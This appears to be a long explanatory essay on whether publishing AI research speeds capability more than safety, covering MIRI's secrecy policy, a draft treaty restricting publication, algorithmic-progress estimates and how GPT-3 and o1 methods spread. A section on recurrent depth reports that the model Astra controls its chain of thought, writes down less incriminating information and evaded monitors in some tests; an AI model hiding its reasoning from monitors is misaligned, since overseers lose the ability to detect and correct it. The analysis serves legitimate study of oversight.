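MIRI expected its secrecy policy to have significant drawbacks. It would have more trouble recruiting and assessing researchers and would get less useful feedback from visitors and scholars elsewhere. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Researchers outside MIRI would progress more slowly without its ideas, and keeping secrets would create social difficulties and extra administration. MIRI planned to make up for some of the lost recruiting and was not very worried about slowing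 down outsiders, but it thought it would probably face the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, when it needed money more and put more effort into outreach.

Conjecture, which also worked on alignment, had a similar worry. It assumed that some of its alignment research would reveal ways to make AI more capable, so staff had to mark every internal project as secret, private or public. This meant someone had to choose a level of secrecy for each project, whereas MIRI's results stayed private by default.

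### What became of the research

In December 2019 MIRI's staff thought they were making steady progress, although the concrete results had disappointed them. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main effort. Soares was unsure whether the team had executed it badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong. Some researchers left MIRI, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

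MIRI did make some of its research public during these years, including new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents, but warned that this work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

MIRI's secrecy did not quickly cut off its funding. In 2020 it reported $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, roughly two-thirds of the total, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors. It didn't hold a formal fundraiser that winter. A foundation that gives millions can ask for private briefings, unlike small donors, who have to rely on what MIRI publishes.

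In late 2025 one outside commenter asked MIRI for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The commenter thought withholding most of the work might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but was a poor approach to public fundraising. Even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could report the hours worked, the general type of project and whether it was still running.

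A MIRI employee replied that the comment somewhat overstated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. MIRI had closed its research by default for that reason, but it withheld complete lists so that it could try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. The employee said that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. This answer is candid, but it gives small donors little new information.

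Other safety researchers lost more from secrecy than donors did. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls MIRI's secrecy understandable but says that, for some areas of research, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried, what had failed or why. An account of a failed method could save others from repeating it. It would also be less likely to help a careless developer than an account of a successful one, although parts of a failed alignment method could still be useful for something else.

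MIRI's experience shows that a small organisation can keep years of research mostly private and still pay its staff, and that outsiders may learn very little from such research even after the organisation has given up on it. This one case can't show that secrecy caused the research to fail, because the problem was very hard, Soares did not list secrecy among the possible causes, and no comparable group tried the same research in the open. It also can't show that secrecy prevented any harm, because outsiders can't examine the ideas that MIRI kept back.

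### A legal ban on publishing

By 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This changed what MIRI hoped to achieve through secrecy, which in 2018 had covered only its own results and not what others published.

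In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all on MIRI's technical governance team, drafted a possible treaty. They define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but want to stop development earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

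Alexander's Dr. Good could build a safe AI if he had enough time. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how, so no developer is careful enough to trust with the design. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposal calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI using present methods. The treaty would therefore forbid the research as well as its publication. Under a working ban, nobody would have the design, whereas ordinary secrecy leaves it with a small group, which is what Goertzel and Kokotajlo feared.

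A coalition led by the United States and China would first limit how much computation developers may use to train a model. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and would have to approve and monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so nobody could legally train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models.

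These limits would gradually stop working if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a system needs $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years it needs

$$C_t=\frac{C_0}{3^{t}}$$

At this rate, a system that needs $10^{24}$ operations today would need $10^{22}$ in about 4.2 years. A developer could then train it without approval or monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer architecture alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

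Article VIII of the draft defines four kinds of restricted research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop
- methods for training across scattered sites, or otherwise getting around the limits
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

Under the draft, an international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the body review it. They would have to prevent banned research completely, and they "must not assist, encourage, or share" it. Forbidden help would include publishing and teaching, as well as funding and hosting. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

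Each country would set up an agency to tell researchers where the limits are, penalise violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced systems. They suggest that countries start with domestic restrictions on publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

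Scher and colleagues agree with critics that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and concede that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise computing. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its makers can control it, but the treaty's main rationale is that they probably couldn't control it.

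The law is also uncertain, at least in the United States. The draft's closest model is the American rule that certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case might have let it decide, but the government dropped the case.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* quotes a slogan from the dispute over banning open-weight models, "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Outlaws would be less of a problem for the treaty than for a ban on downloads, because the coalition would also track the chips they need. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with common hardware could work on an alternative to today's methods, and inspectors might not notice. They also accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government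 was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as confidence-building measures between countries.

The hardest problem may be deciding which papers to ban. Scher and colleagues use the transformer as an example of the sudden progress they want to prevent. But its inventors presented it as a method for machine translation, the kind of specific application the treaty would leave alone, so an official reading the paper in 2017 would have had little reason to object. Soares dealt with the same problem at MIRI by keeping nearly everything private until someone made a case for releasing it. A government that tried this would have to withhold much harmless research, and the ban could not be as narrow as Scher and colleagues hope.

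## Does publication speed up capability more than safety?

Publishing an idea speeds up the field by no more than the time others would have needed to find it themselves. If a rival would have found the same method in four months, publishing it today can bring AGI forward by at most four months, however good the method is.

The acceleration can also be smaller than that. Suppose AGI is 60 months away at the field's normal pace, and a new idea would save 12 months. If its holder publishes now, AGI arrives in month 48. If the holder keeps quiet and another group finds the idea in month 6, AGI can still arrive in month 48, because the field still saves the full 12 months. But if nobody can begin the later steps without the idea, the six-month wait delays AGI by six months. Most ideas are probably between these two cases.

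Bostrom pointed out that openness also spares research groups from duplicating each other's work. This moves the acceleration closer to the limit but not past it, because a field that finds the idea in month 6 then has everything the open field had at the start, plus six months of other results. He also cited an economic model in which, under some assumptions, giving inventions away slows growth because it drives out more commercial research than it replaces. On balance, he still thought one developer's decision to publish basic research would plausibly speed up progress.

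Rediscovery times are hard to observe because groups that keep a method secret rarely say when they discovered it. The public learned only decades later that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had discovered public-key cryptography before academics did. Reasoning models are a more recent case. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results that convinced the company it could scale up such models came in mid-2023. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing a full training method, and DeepSeek published its own in January 2025.

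The public waited about 18 months for a detailed method after OpenAI's first results, and about four months after the release of o1. The longer figure may overstate the time others needed, since another group could have had the idea earlier and also kept it quiet. The shorter figure probably understates it, because DeepSeek already knew by then that such a model could work. The longer figure is more relevant to someone with an unpublished design, but it can only be known once a detailed method is public.

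### Who gains more from openness?

Bostrom expected general openness to help safety research less than other AI research. He thought safety researchers would share their work fairly freely anyway, so they had less to gain from more openness. If capability research sped up and safety research did not, less of the safety work would be complete when advanced AI became possible. There would also be less time for other preparations, such as better institutions and international coordination.

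MIRI's decision to withhold alignment ideas that might help capability is an exception to the first premise. The more important objection is that safety researchers also learn from capability research, and they can't study an architecture they have never seen. Outsiders who don't know what a model's parts are and how they connect can test what it does, but they can't trace how it reaches an answer.

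Bostrom's own argument partly supports this objection. He considered the possibility that developers can't invent or install some necessary part of a control mechanism until the rest of the system is highly developed. If control depends so closely on the particular system, years of general safety work can't fully replace access to the design. Publishing it early would let outside researchers start working on control before anyone finished building the system.

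The developer's own safety team already has the design, so publication adds only the work of outside safety researchers. How much they could do depends on whether they need a running system. Many more people work on capability than on safety, so most readers of a new design will probably want to make it perform better. Safety research does gain something from publication, but this doesn't show that it gains more than capability research does.

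Faster progress could also have benefits. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, which matters a great deal to anyone who prioritizes people alive today and expects advanced AI to save lives. AGI might also arrive in time to prevent some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. These benefits would require the AI to be under control, so it still matters whether publication speeds up capability more than safety.

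### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and are not a forecast. AGI is $C=60$ months away, and adequate safety work will take $S=66$ months, so safety will be 6 months late. Publication makes capability research faster by a fraction $c$ and safety research faster by a fraction $s$. The new shortfall is

$$\frac{S}{1+s}-\frac{C}{1+c}$$

If capability research goes 10% faster and safety research 20% faster, AGI arrives after $60/1.1\approx54.5$ months and the safety work takes $66/1.2=55$ months, so the shortfall shrinks to about half a month. If the two rates are swapped, AGI arrives after $60/1.2=50$ months and the safety work takes $66/1.1=60$ months, so the shortfall grows to 10 months.

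| Effect of publication | AGI arrives (months) | Safety work ready (months) | Shortfall (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Capability 10% faster, safety 20% faster | 54.5 | 55 | 0.5 |
| Capability 20% faster, safety 10% faster | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Both 10% faster | 54.5 | 60 | 5.5 |

When capability and safety work both go 10% faster, the shortfall shrinks slightly because the same percentage takes more months off the longer task. If publication speeds up capability by 10%, it has to speed up safety by about 9% to leave the shortfall at 6 months, and by 21% to eliminate it.

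A speed-up that looks small as a percentage can be large in months. Over 60 months, a 10% speed-up brings AGI forward by about five and a half months, and a 20% speed-up by ten. By the rediscovery limit, effects this large require that, without publication, no one else would have obtained the design for at least that long. If rivals were only two months behind, publication could speed up capability by at most about 3%, since $60/58\approx1.03$, and safety work would need to gain only two months for publication to break even.

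To replace these numbers with real ones, someone would have to estimate the rediscovery time, perhaps from how many groups are working on the same problem and how close they seem. They would also have to estimate how many months of safety work outsiders could save by reading the design. That depends on how much of the remaining work is specific to the design and whether more people can shorten it, since some experiments can't begin until others finish. The 66-month figure also depends on someone being able to tell when safety work is adequate. Researchers have tried to measure progress in capability on a common scale, but safety research has no comparable measure.

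### How much do single ideas matter?

Most of these measurements are of algorithmic progress, the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. The threefold annual estimate in MIRI's draft treaty is based on language models trained between 2012 and 2023. Two analyses from December 2025 used newer models and found faster progress.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated how much less computing later models needed to match the ability of earlier ones. Tests of AI quickly become too easy, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. The researchers therefore used models that had taken several tests to put all the tests and models on one scale of difficulty and ability. Their estimates were higher than previous ones but broadly consistent with them.

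Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, got a much higher number in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, he fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computing than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes implied that the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 60 each year, while the median slope implied a factor of 16. Scher warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. He forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

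The estimates disagree partly because the older one covers only a model's initial training, whereas Scher also counted the improvements developers make afterwards. He measured the resources a follower needs to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. A follower can learn from a stronger model's answers, as DeepSeek's smaller models did, so the resources needed to catch up may fall faster than the front-runners advance.

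Neither analysis separates ideas that companies read about in papers from ideas they discovered privately and kept secret. These rates also don't show how much any single idea contributed.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to answer that last question in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, then trained small models with and without the period's main innovations to see how much each helped. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Others from the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

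Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the size of the training run. The transformer's advantage over the older networks it replaced grew with computing power, whereas many other innovations gave much the same benefit at every scale. By extrapolating to the largest models, the researchers could account for a gain of about 6,930 times, most of it from the transformer. So the draft treaty's figure of 7.2 for the transformer can't be right at every scale. The extrapolation is uncertain, because they didn't train models at the largest scale.

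An idea's importance is hard to judge before publication. Most innovations mattered little, so publishing the average method probably speeds up the field very little. But one published architecture accounted for most of the measured progress, and a small experiment would have badly underestimated it. A designer who finds a minor improvement on a small model therefore can't assume that the idea is minor.

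A more recent estimate follows the same pattern. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) argue that language models should pass each word through many more layers, the successive stages of calculation in a network. They report that greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ operations, and they project a factor of 3.1 at $10^{26}$. The projected gain equals about a year of progress if training efficiency triples annually, or about five months if it grows sixteenfold. The projection spans a millionfold increase in computing and comes from the company developing the idea.

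Even if the gain is real and amounts to a year's worth of progress, publishing the method could speed up the field by less than a year, because someone else might well find a way to add layers within months. Vegesna and Dahal point out that models have stayed near 100 layers since GPT-3, six years earlier, so adding more is an obvious idea to every developer.

### Research that crosses over

Safety research can also speed up capability, and the H3 architecture is a well-documented case. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, described induction heads, small mechanisms inside transformers that copy patterns. If a text contains the name "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, an induction head uses what followed "Harry" the first time to make "Potter" more likely. Anthropic studied such mechanisms because understanding how a model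 works internally may help people catch it misbehaving.

Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used the idea to design a competitor to the transformer in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). State space models handle long texts with less computation than attention, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested existing state space models on simple artificial tasks, including one that required them to act like an induction head. The models did badly. The team concluded that the models had trouble remembering earlier words and comparing words across a text, and built H3 to do both.

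H3 came close to the transformer on ordinary text, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer. This is the kind of crossover that worried MIRI, and it took only months, but it is weaker evidence that publishing the safety work sped up AI. Machine-learning researchers already knew the other artificial task, which tested whether a model could recall paired items, and it exposed similar weaknesses. Fu and colleagues might have reached the same diagnosis without induction heads, perhaps a little later. State space models also did not replace transformers as the basis of the leading language models.

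Open models have also helped safety researchers. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in much smaller open-weight models, including one with only half a billion parameters, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In a companion study of a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with the bad behaviour. Removing it suppressed most of that behaviour, even in versions trained on different data.

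An outsider can't do that through a chat window. But the researchers needed Qwen's weights and architecture more than Alibaba's training recipe, so this is better evidence for releasing models than for publishing complete designs.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a model that had never read about biological threats would be harder to misuse. They removed such text from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training, although they could still use dangerous information given to them. The experiment requires running the whole training process, which finished weights alone don't allow. Researchers outside the large companies rely on open recipes and data to do this.

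Some research helps both safety and capability. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes a claim by the doctoral student Rikiya Takehi and his collaborators that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could work out what a small model did by reading its weights. It recognised one that played the video game Pong, and it edited a small language model so that its score on a mathematics test rose sixfold. Some observers hoped this ability would offer a new way to catch misbehaviour, while others worried that an AI might use it to improve itself. The repaired models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thought Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people.

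If Barez is right, AI systems now learn from published research, as their developers do. This could be a particular problem for safety papers, because a paper explaining how developers monitor a model may end up in the next model's training data. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises this as one possible reason why newer models are better at controlling what their monitors see, though nobody has shown that it is the reason. If it is, publishing some kinds of safety research makes later systems less safe, even if no developer uses the research carelessly.

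### Recurrent depth

Researchers developed the recurrent-depth architecture in public, and the dispute over OpenAI's use of it shows how hard it is to trace the effects of publication. A normal transformer passes information through its layers once for each token it produces. To work on a hard problem, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, and reads them back in. A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes information through some of its layers several times before it writes anything.

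Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives an example with four layers in which information goes through layers 2 and 3 three times, so its full path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The four layers do eight layers' worth of processing without the memory that eight separate layers would need. But the extra processing takes the form of long lists of numbers, which people can't read. Safety researchers call such hidden reasoning "neuralese" and worry about it because developers monitor the written chain of thought for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't.

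Researchers had worked on looped transformers in public for years. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, the work runs from the Universal Transformer of 2018 to recent models such as ByteDance's Ouro. Another Chinese site, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), describes a 2025 Google paper in which a transformer with $k$ layers, looped $L$ times, came close to an ordinary one with $k\times L$ layers on many reasoning tasks. Other researchers built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that could use as much computation on a problem as a model with about 50 billion.

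Because this work was public, safety researchers could respond to it before any leading company was known to use it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI (including Pachocki), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called readable reasoning a unique opportunity for safety and recommended more research into monitoring it. The Information, a technology publication, later noted that the paper had cited a study of latent reasoning similar to the technique OpenAI reportedly used. Nobody could have warned about an architecture that existed only inside one company, so publishing the design had a real benefit, although the warning did not keep the technique out of a leading model if the reports are correct.

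On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence in his public reply, where he said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". When Hashim asked for more, OpenAI referred him back to that reply. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

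OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to write down incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI told it to. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall and less likely to break security restrictions. The overview doesn't mention recurrent depth.

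OpenAI's researchers deny that one of these two facts caused the other. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". His job at the company is a reason for caution, but he also said publicly that he was deeply worried about losing the ability to monitor models, so he doesn't seem to have been downplaying the problem.

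The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also rejects the connection. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), he treats the reports about Astra's architecture as rumours. As 华尔街见闻 presents his argument, a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less often, so it writes less intermediate reasoning. Luna, a sibling model of Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This plausibly explains a shorter chain of thought, but it explains less well why Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there.

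Others suspect that the architecture did contribute. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a looped model can do more between written tokens, and concludes that part of the drop seems to be a by-product of the architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that OpenAI uses looping only a little and that it believes its own explanation, but argues that the drop was too large for the usual gains in capability to explain. Settling the question would require training similar models with and without looping and comparing them, which none of these writers can do from outside OpenAI.

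The number Pachocki gave is still informative. For monitoring purposes, looping through 100 layers twice is much like building a model with 200 layers, which OpenAI could have done without alarming anyone. The danger depends on how much a model can work out before it has to write something down. If Astra can do at most twice as much as GPT-4 in one pass, it still has to write out its reasoning on hard problems. Several critics were less alarmed after they saw the figure, which would do little to help a rival copy the design.

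Many of the experts Kahn spoke to were more worried about what other companies would do. If looping makes models cheaper, competitors may use more of it until their models hardly need to write down their reasoning. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Astral Codex Ten got a much lower estimate of the benefit from an AI model. In that estimate, doubling the layers by looping was worth about 3% of a model generation, compared with 25% for doubling them with real layers. An AI model's guess is very weak evidence, but it can be hard to judge the value of even a published architecture before someone tries it at full scale.

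No public evidence settles whether the open papers led OpenAI to recurrent depth. *Astra is hard to monitor* says The Information reported that Astra's technique drew at least partly on one of the papers, but in the passage it quotes, The Information only calls the two similar. OpenAI's researchers could have read the papers, developed the idea on their own, or both. Running the same layers again is a fairly natural idea for anyone trying to save memory, so the rediscovery time may have been short. About eight years passed between the Universal Transformer and the first reports of looping in a leading model, which suggests that publishing an architecture doesn't guarantee its quick use at scale.

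The published papers on looping made the risk visible early, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's design, so outside researchers don't know how much looping its models use and find it hard to tell how serious the risk now is. They have had to argue over an anonymous leak and one number from a social media post. Pachocki worried that confused reporting might push other companies into a race towards models nobody can monitor. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a later version of the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring even better in some tests.

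## Do published designs reach careless or hostile developers, and would secrecy stop them?

Publishing a design helps a careless or hostile developer only if that developer can use it and would not have got it some other way. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, built a framework that covers these two conditions and how much the same publication helps people prevent harm. They wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, so they called the two sides attackers and defenders, but in an appendix they suggested that much of the analysis also applies to negligent users.

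### Attackers and defenders

Attackers can get unpublished knowledge by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession", and the more likely it is, the less difference publication makes. To use published research, attackers have to understand it and have the skills and equipment to apply it. Even defensive research can help them, since a description of a detection system may show how to evade it.

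Publication helps defenders if it gives them an idea they would not have had or warns them about a danger they had missed. A warning is redundant if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. Once defenders know about the danger, the benefit depends on how many people look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and what it costs to put in place.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what they would want the whole field to do, and set aside the common argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Otherwise each group could publish because it expects the others to, and attackers would get all the research. This rule is sensible for a profession but less helpful to one designer whose rivals will publish next month regardless, because that designer's silence would delay careless developers by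 only a month.

Publication makes the most difference to developers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose a developer could use a published design with probability $a$, and that a developer able to use it would have obtained it in time anyway with probability $d$. Publication then raises the chance that this developer builds the system by

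$$a(1-d)$$

The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Developer | Could use the design ($a$) | Would have had it anyway ($d$) | Increase from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 95% | 80% | 19 points |
| Well-funded follower | 60% | 20% | 48 points |
| Small group with little computing power | 2% | 1% | 2 points |

On these numbers, the developer to worry about is a well-funded follower who has chips and engineers but lacks the idea. Alexander's Dr. Amoral fits this description better than a terrorist does. Who benefits also depends on what the designer publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe expected scientific insight to help strong developers who could not quite have found it themselves, code to help less skilled developers, and weights to help those who can't pay for training.

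### Why software flaws are a poor guide

AI researchers have borrowed many ideas about disclosure from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term security researchers use for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code so others could study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, whereas OpenAI waited several.

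Shevlane and Dafoe explain why openness often works for software flaws. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Websites can apply it at once, and many programs on people's own computers update automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves, because finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Writing from inside the profession, Random Developer (2025) likewise says in *Random Developer's Shortform* that responsible disclosure has mostly worked well but depends on the flaws being fixable.

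Publishing other kinds of knowledge helps defenders less. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. A blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

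Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be hard to defend against because it interferes with social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter Grover's articles, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

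They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not measure this fraction, and they left out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, which could outweigh the harm. Most of their examples were tools for deception, which are far from AGI.

The danger of an AGI design may come from a fault in the system itself. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that researchers can then repair the technology before or after they publish it. The timing matters a great deal for careless developers, because someone who has trained a model from a published design doesn't receive an automatic update when an outsider finds a fault. They have to hear about the fault, believe it is serious and perhaps pay to train the model again, which a careless developer is unlikely to do. A safeguard already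 in the published design is more likely to reach them, provided it is cheap and takes effort to remove.

### How the methods behind GPT-3 spread

The spread of GPT-3 shows who could use a published method a few years ago. In a May 2020 paper, OpenAI described the language model's architecture, size and mixture of training data, but it kept the weights private and sold access to the model. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how other groups came to build similar models.

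Large companies were the first to match GPT-3's size. In spring 2021, Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea announced models with about 200 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3's 175 billion. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, followed that summer with a 178-billion-parameter model. None of them let the public download a model of that size. In May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to match GPT-3, and gave the weights to researchers who applied. Two months later, an international collaboration of researchers released BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download. They had trained it on a French public supercomputer.

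EleutherAI, a volunteer group, set out to replicate GPT-3 soon after the paper appeared. It had the published method and capable programmers, but by early 2022 its largest model had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cottier concluded that access to computing power was the main factor in how these models spread, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering.

Meta's experience suggests that developers still needed expertise after designs were published. Its team trained OPT-175B on 992 graphics processors and had to restart the training by hand at least 35 times in about two months, because machines failed or the training became unstable. A paper that explains how a model works may do little to prepare a new team for these problems. Meta also published its logbook, which made training such a model easier for others.

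GPT-3's method was published but stayed out of reach of small groups for about two years. This case can't show what secrecy would have achieved, because OpenAI both published the paper and sold access to the model, so rivals learned the method and saw the results within weeks of each other. Developers also disclosed more then. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, recalled that basically everything about transformers and their initial training had once been public. By 2025, he said, companies relied increasingly on later stages of training and on new architectures that they kept secret, and outsiders did not even know how many parameters the models had. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still kept overtaking each other that year.

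### What o1 gave away

OpenAI kept o1's training recipe secret, but its September 2024 announcement revealed more than that a reasoning model could work. OpenAI said it had trained the model's chain of thought by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding successful attempts. It also published graphs showing that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. A rival could therefore tell which approach to take and that scaling it up would probably improve results. OpenAI still hid the model's full reasoning from users and showed them summaries instead, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

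DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks after OpenAI's, and Alibaba released one the same month. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a training method similar to that of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, the same week R1 came out. All three companies produced reasoning models within about four months of OpenAI's, although OpenAI had not published how it trained its model.

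DeepSeek, however, already had much of the method before o1 came out. In February 2024, seven months earlier, it had published the formula that R1 uses to score each answer against its group. So o1 may mainly have shown that the method was worth scaling up. After R1 came out, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He knew OpenAI's method and had no obvious commercial reason to flatter a rival.

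Selling an AGI system would reveal a good deal even if its design stayed secret. Other capable developers would learn that AGI can be built, and they would probably study the product for clues about how it works. To prevent this, the designer would also have to keep the system's abilities secret, which is hard to do while earning money from it.

R1's report then helped people who were further behind. Within days, Jiayi Pan and other researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a small scale by training a model with 3 billion parameters to solve a number puzzle. They said the computing cost less than $30. The demonstration covered only that puzzle and did not produce a general reasoning model.

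Reproducing DeepSeek's results on a larger model was harder. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The team applied DeepSeek's scoring method to the same 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments. The model scored 30% on the mathematics contest, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. The team concluded that the published account left out important details. After changing several parts of the training, they reached 50% and published their improvements and code in March 2025.

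The gaps in DeepSeek's report therefore did little to stop a company like ByteDance, which filled them in about two months. They would have been a bigger obstacle to a team with fewer engineers and less computing power, until ByteDance published its own recipe. A designer who publishes part of a method should expect others to publish the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that a publication without code or practical tools often leads to further work that makes its ideas easier to apply.

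### Staff, theft and copied outputs

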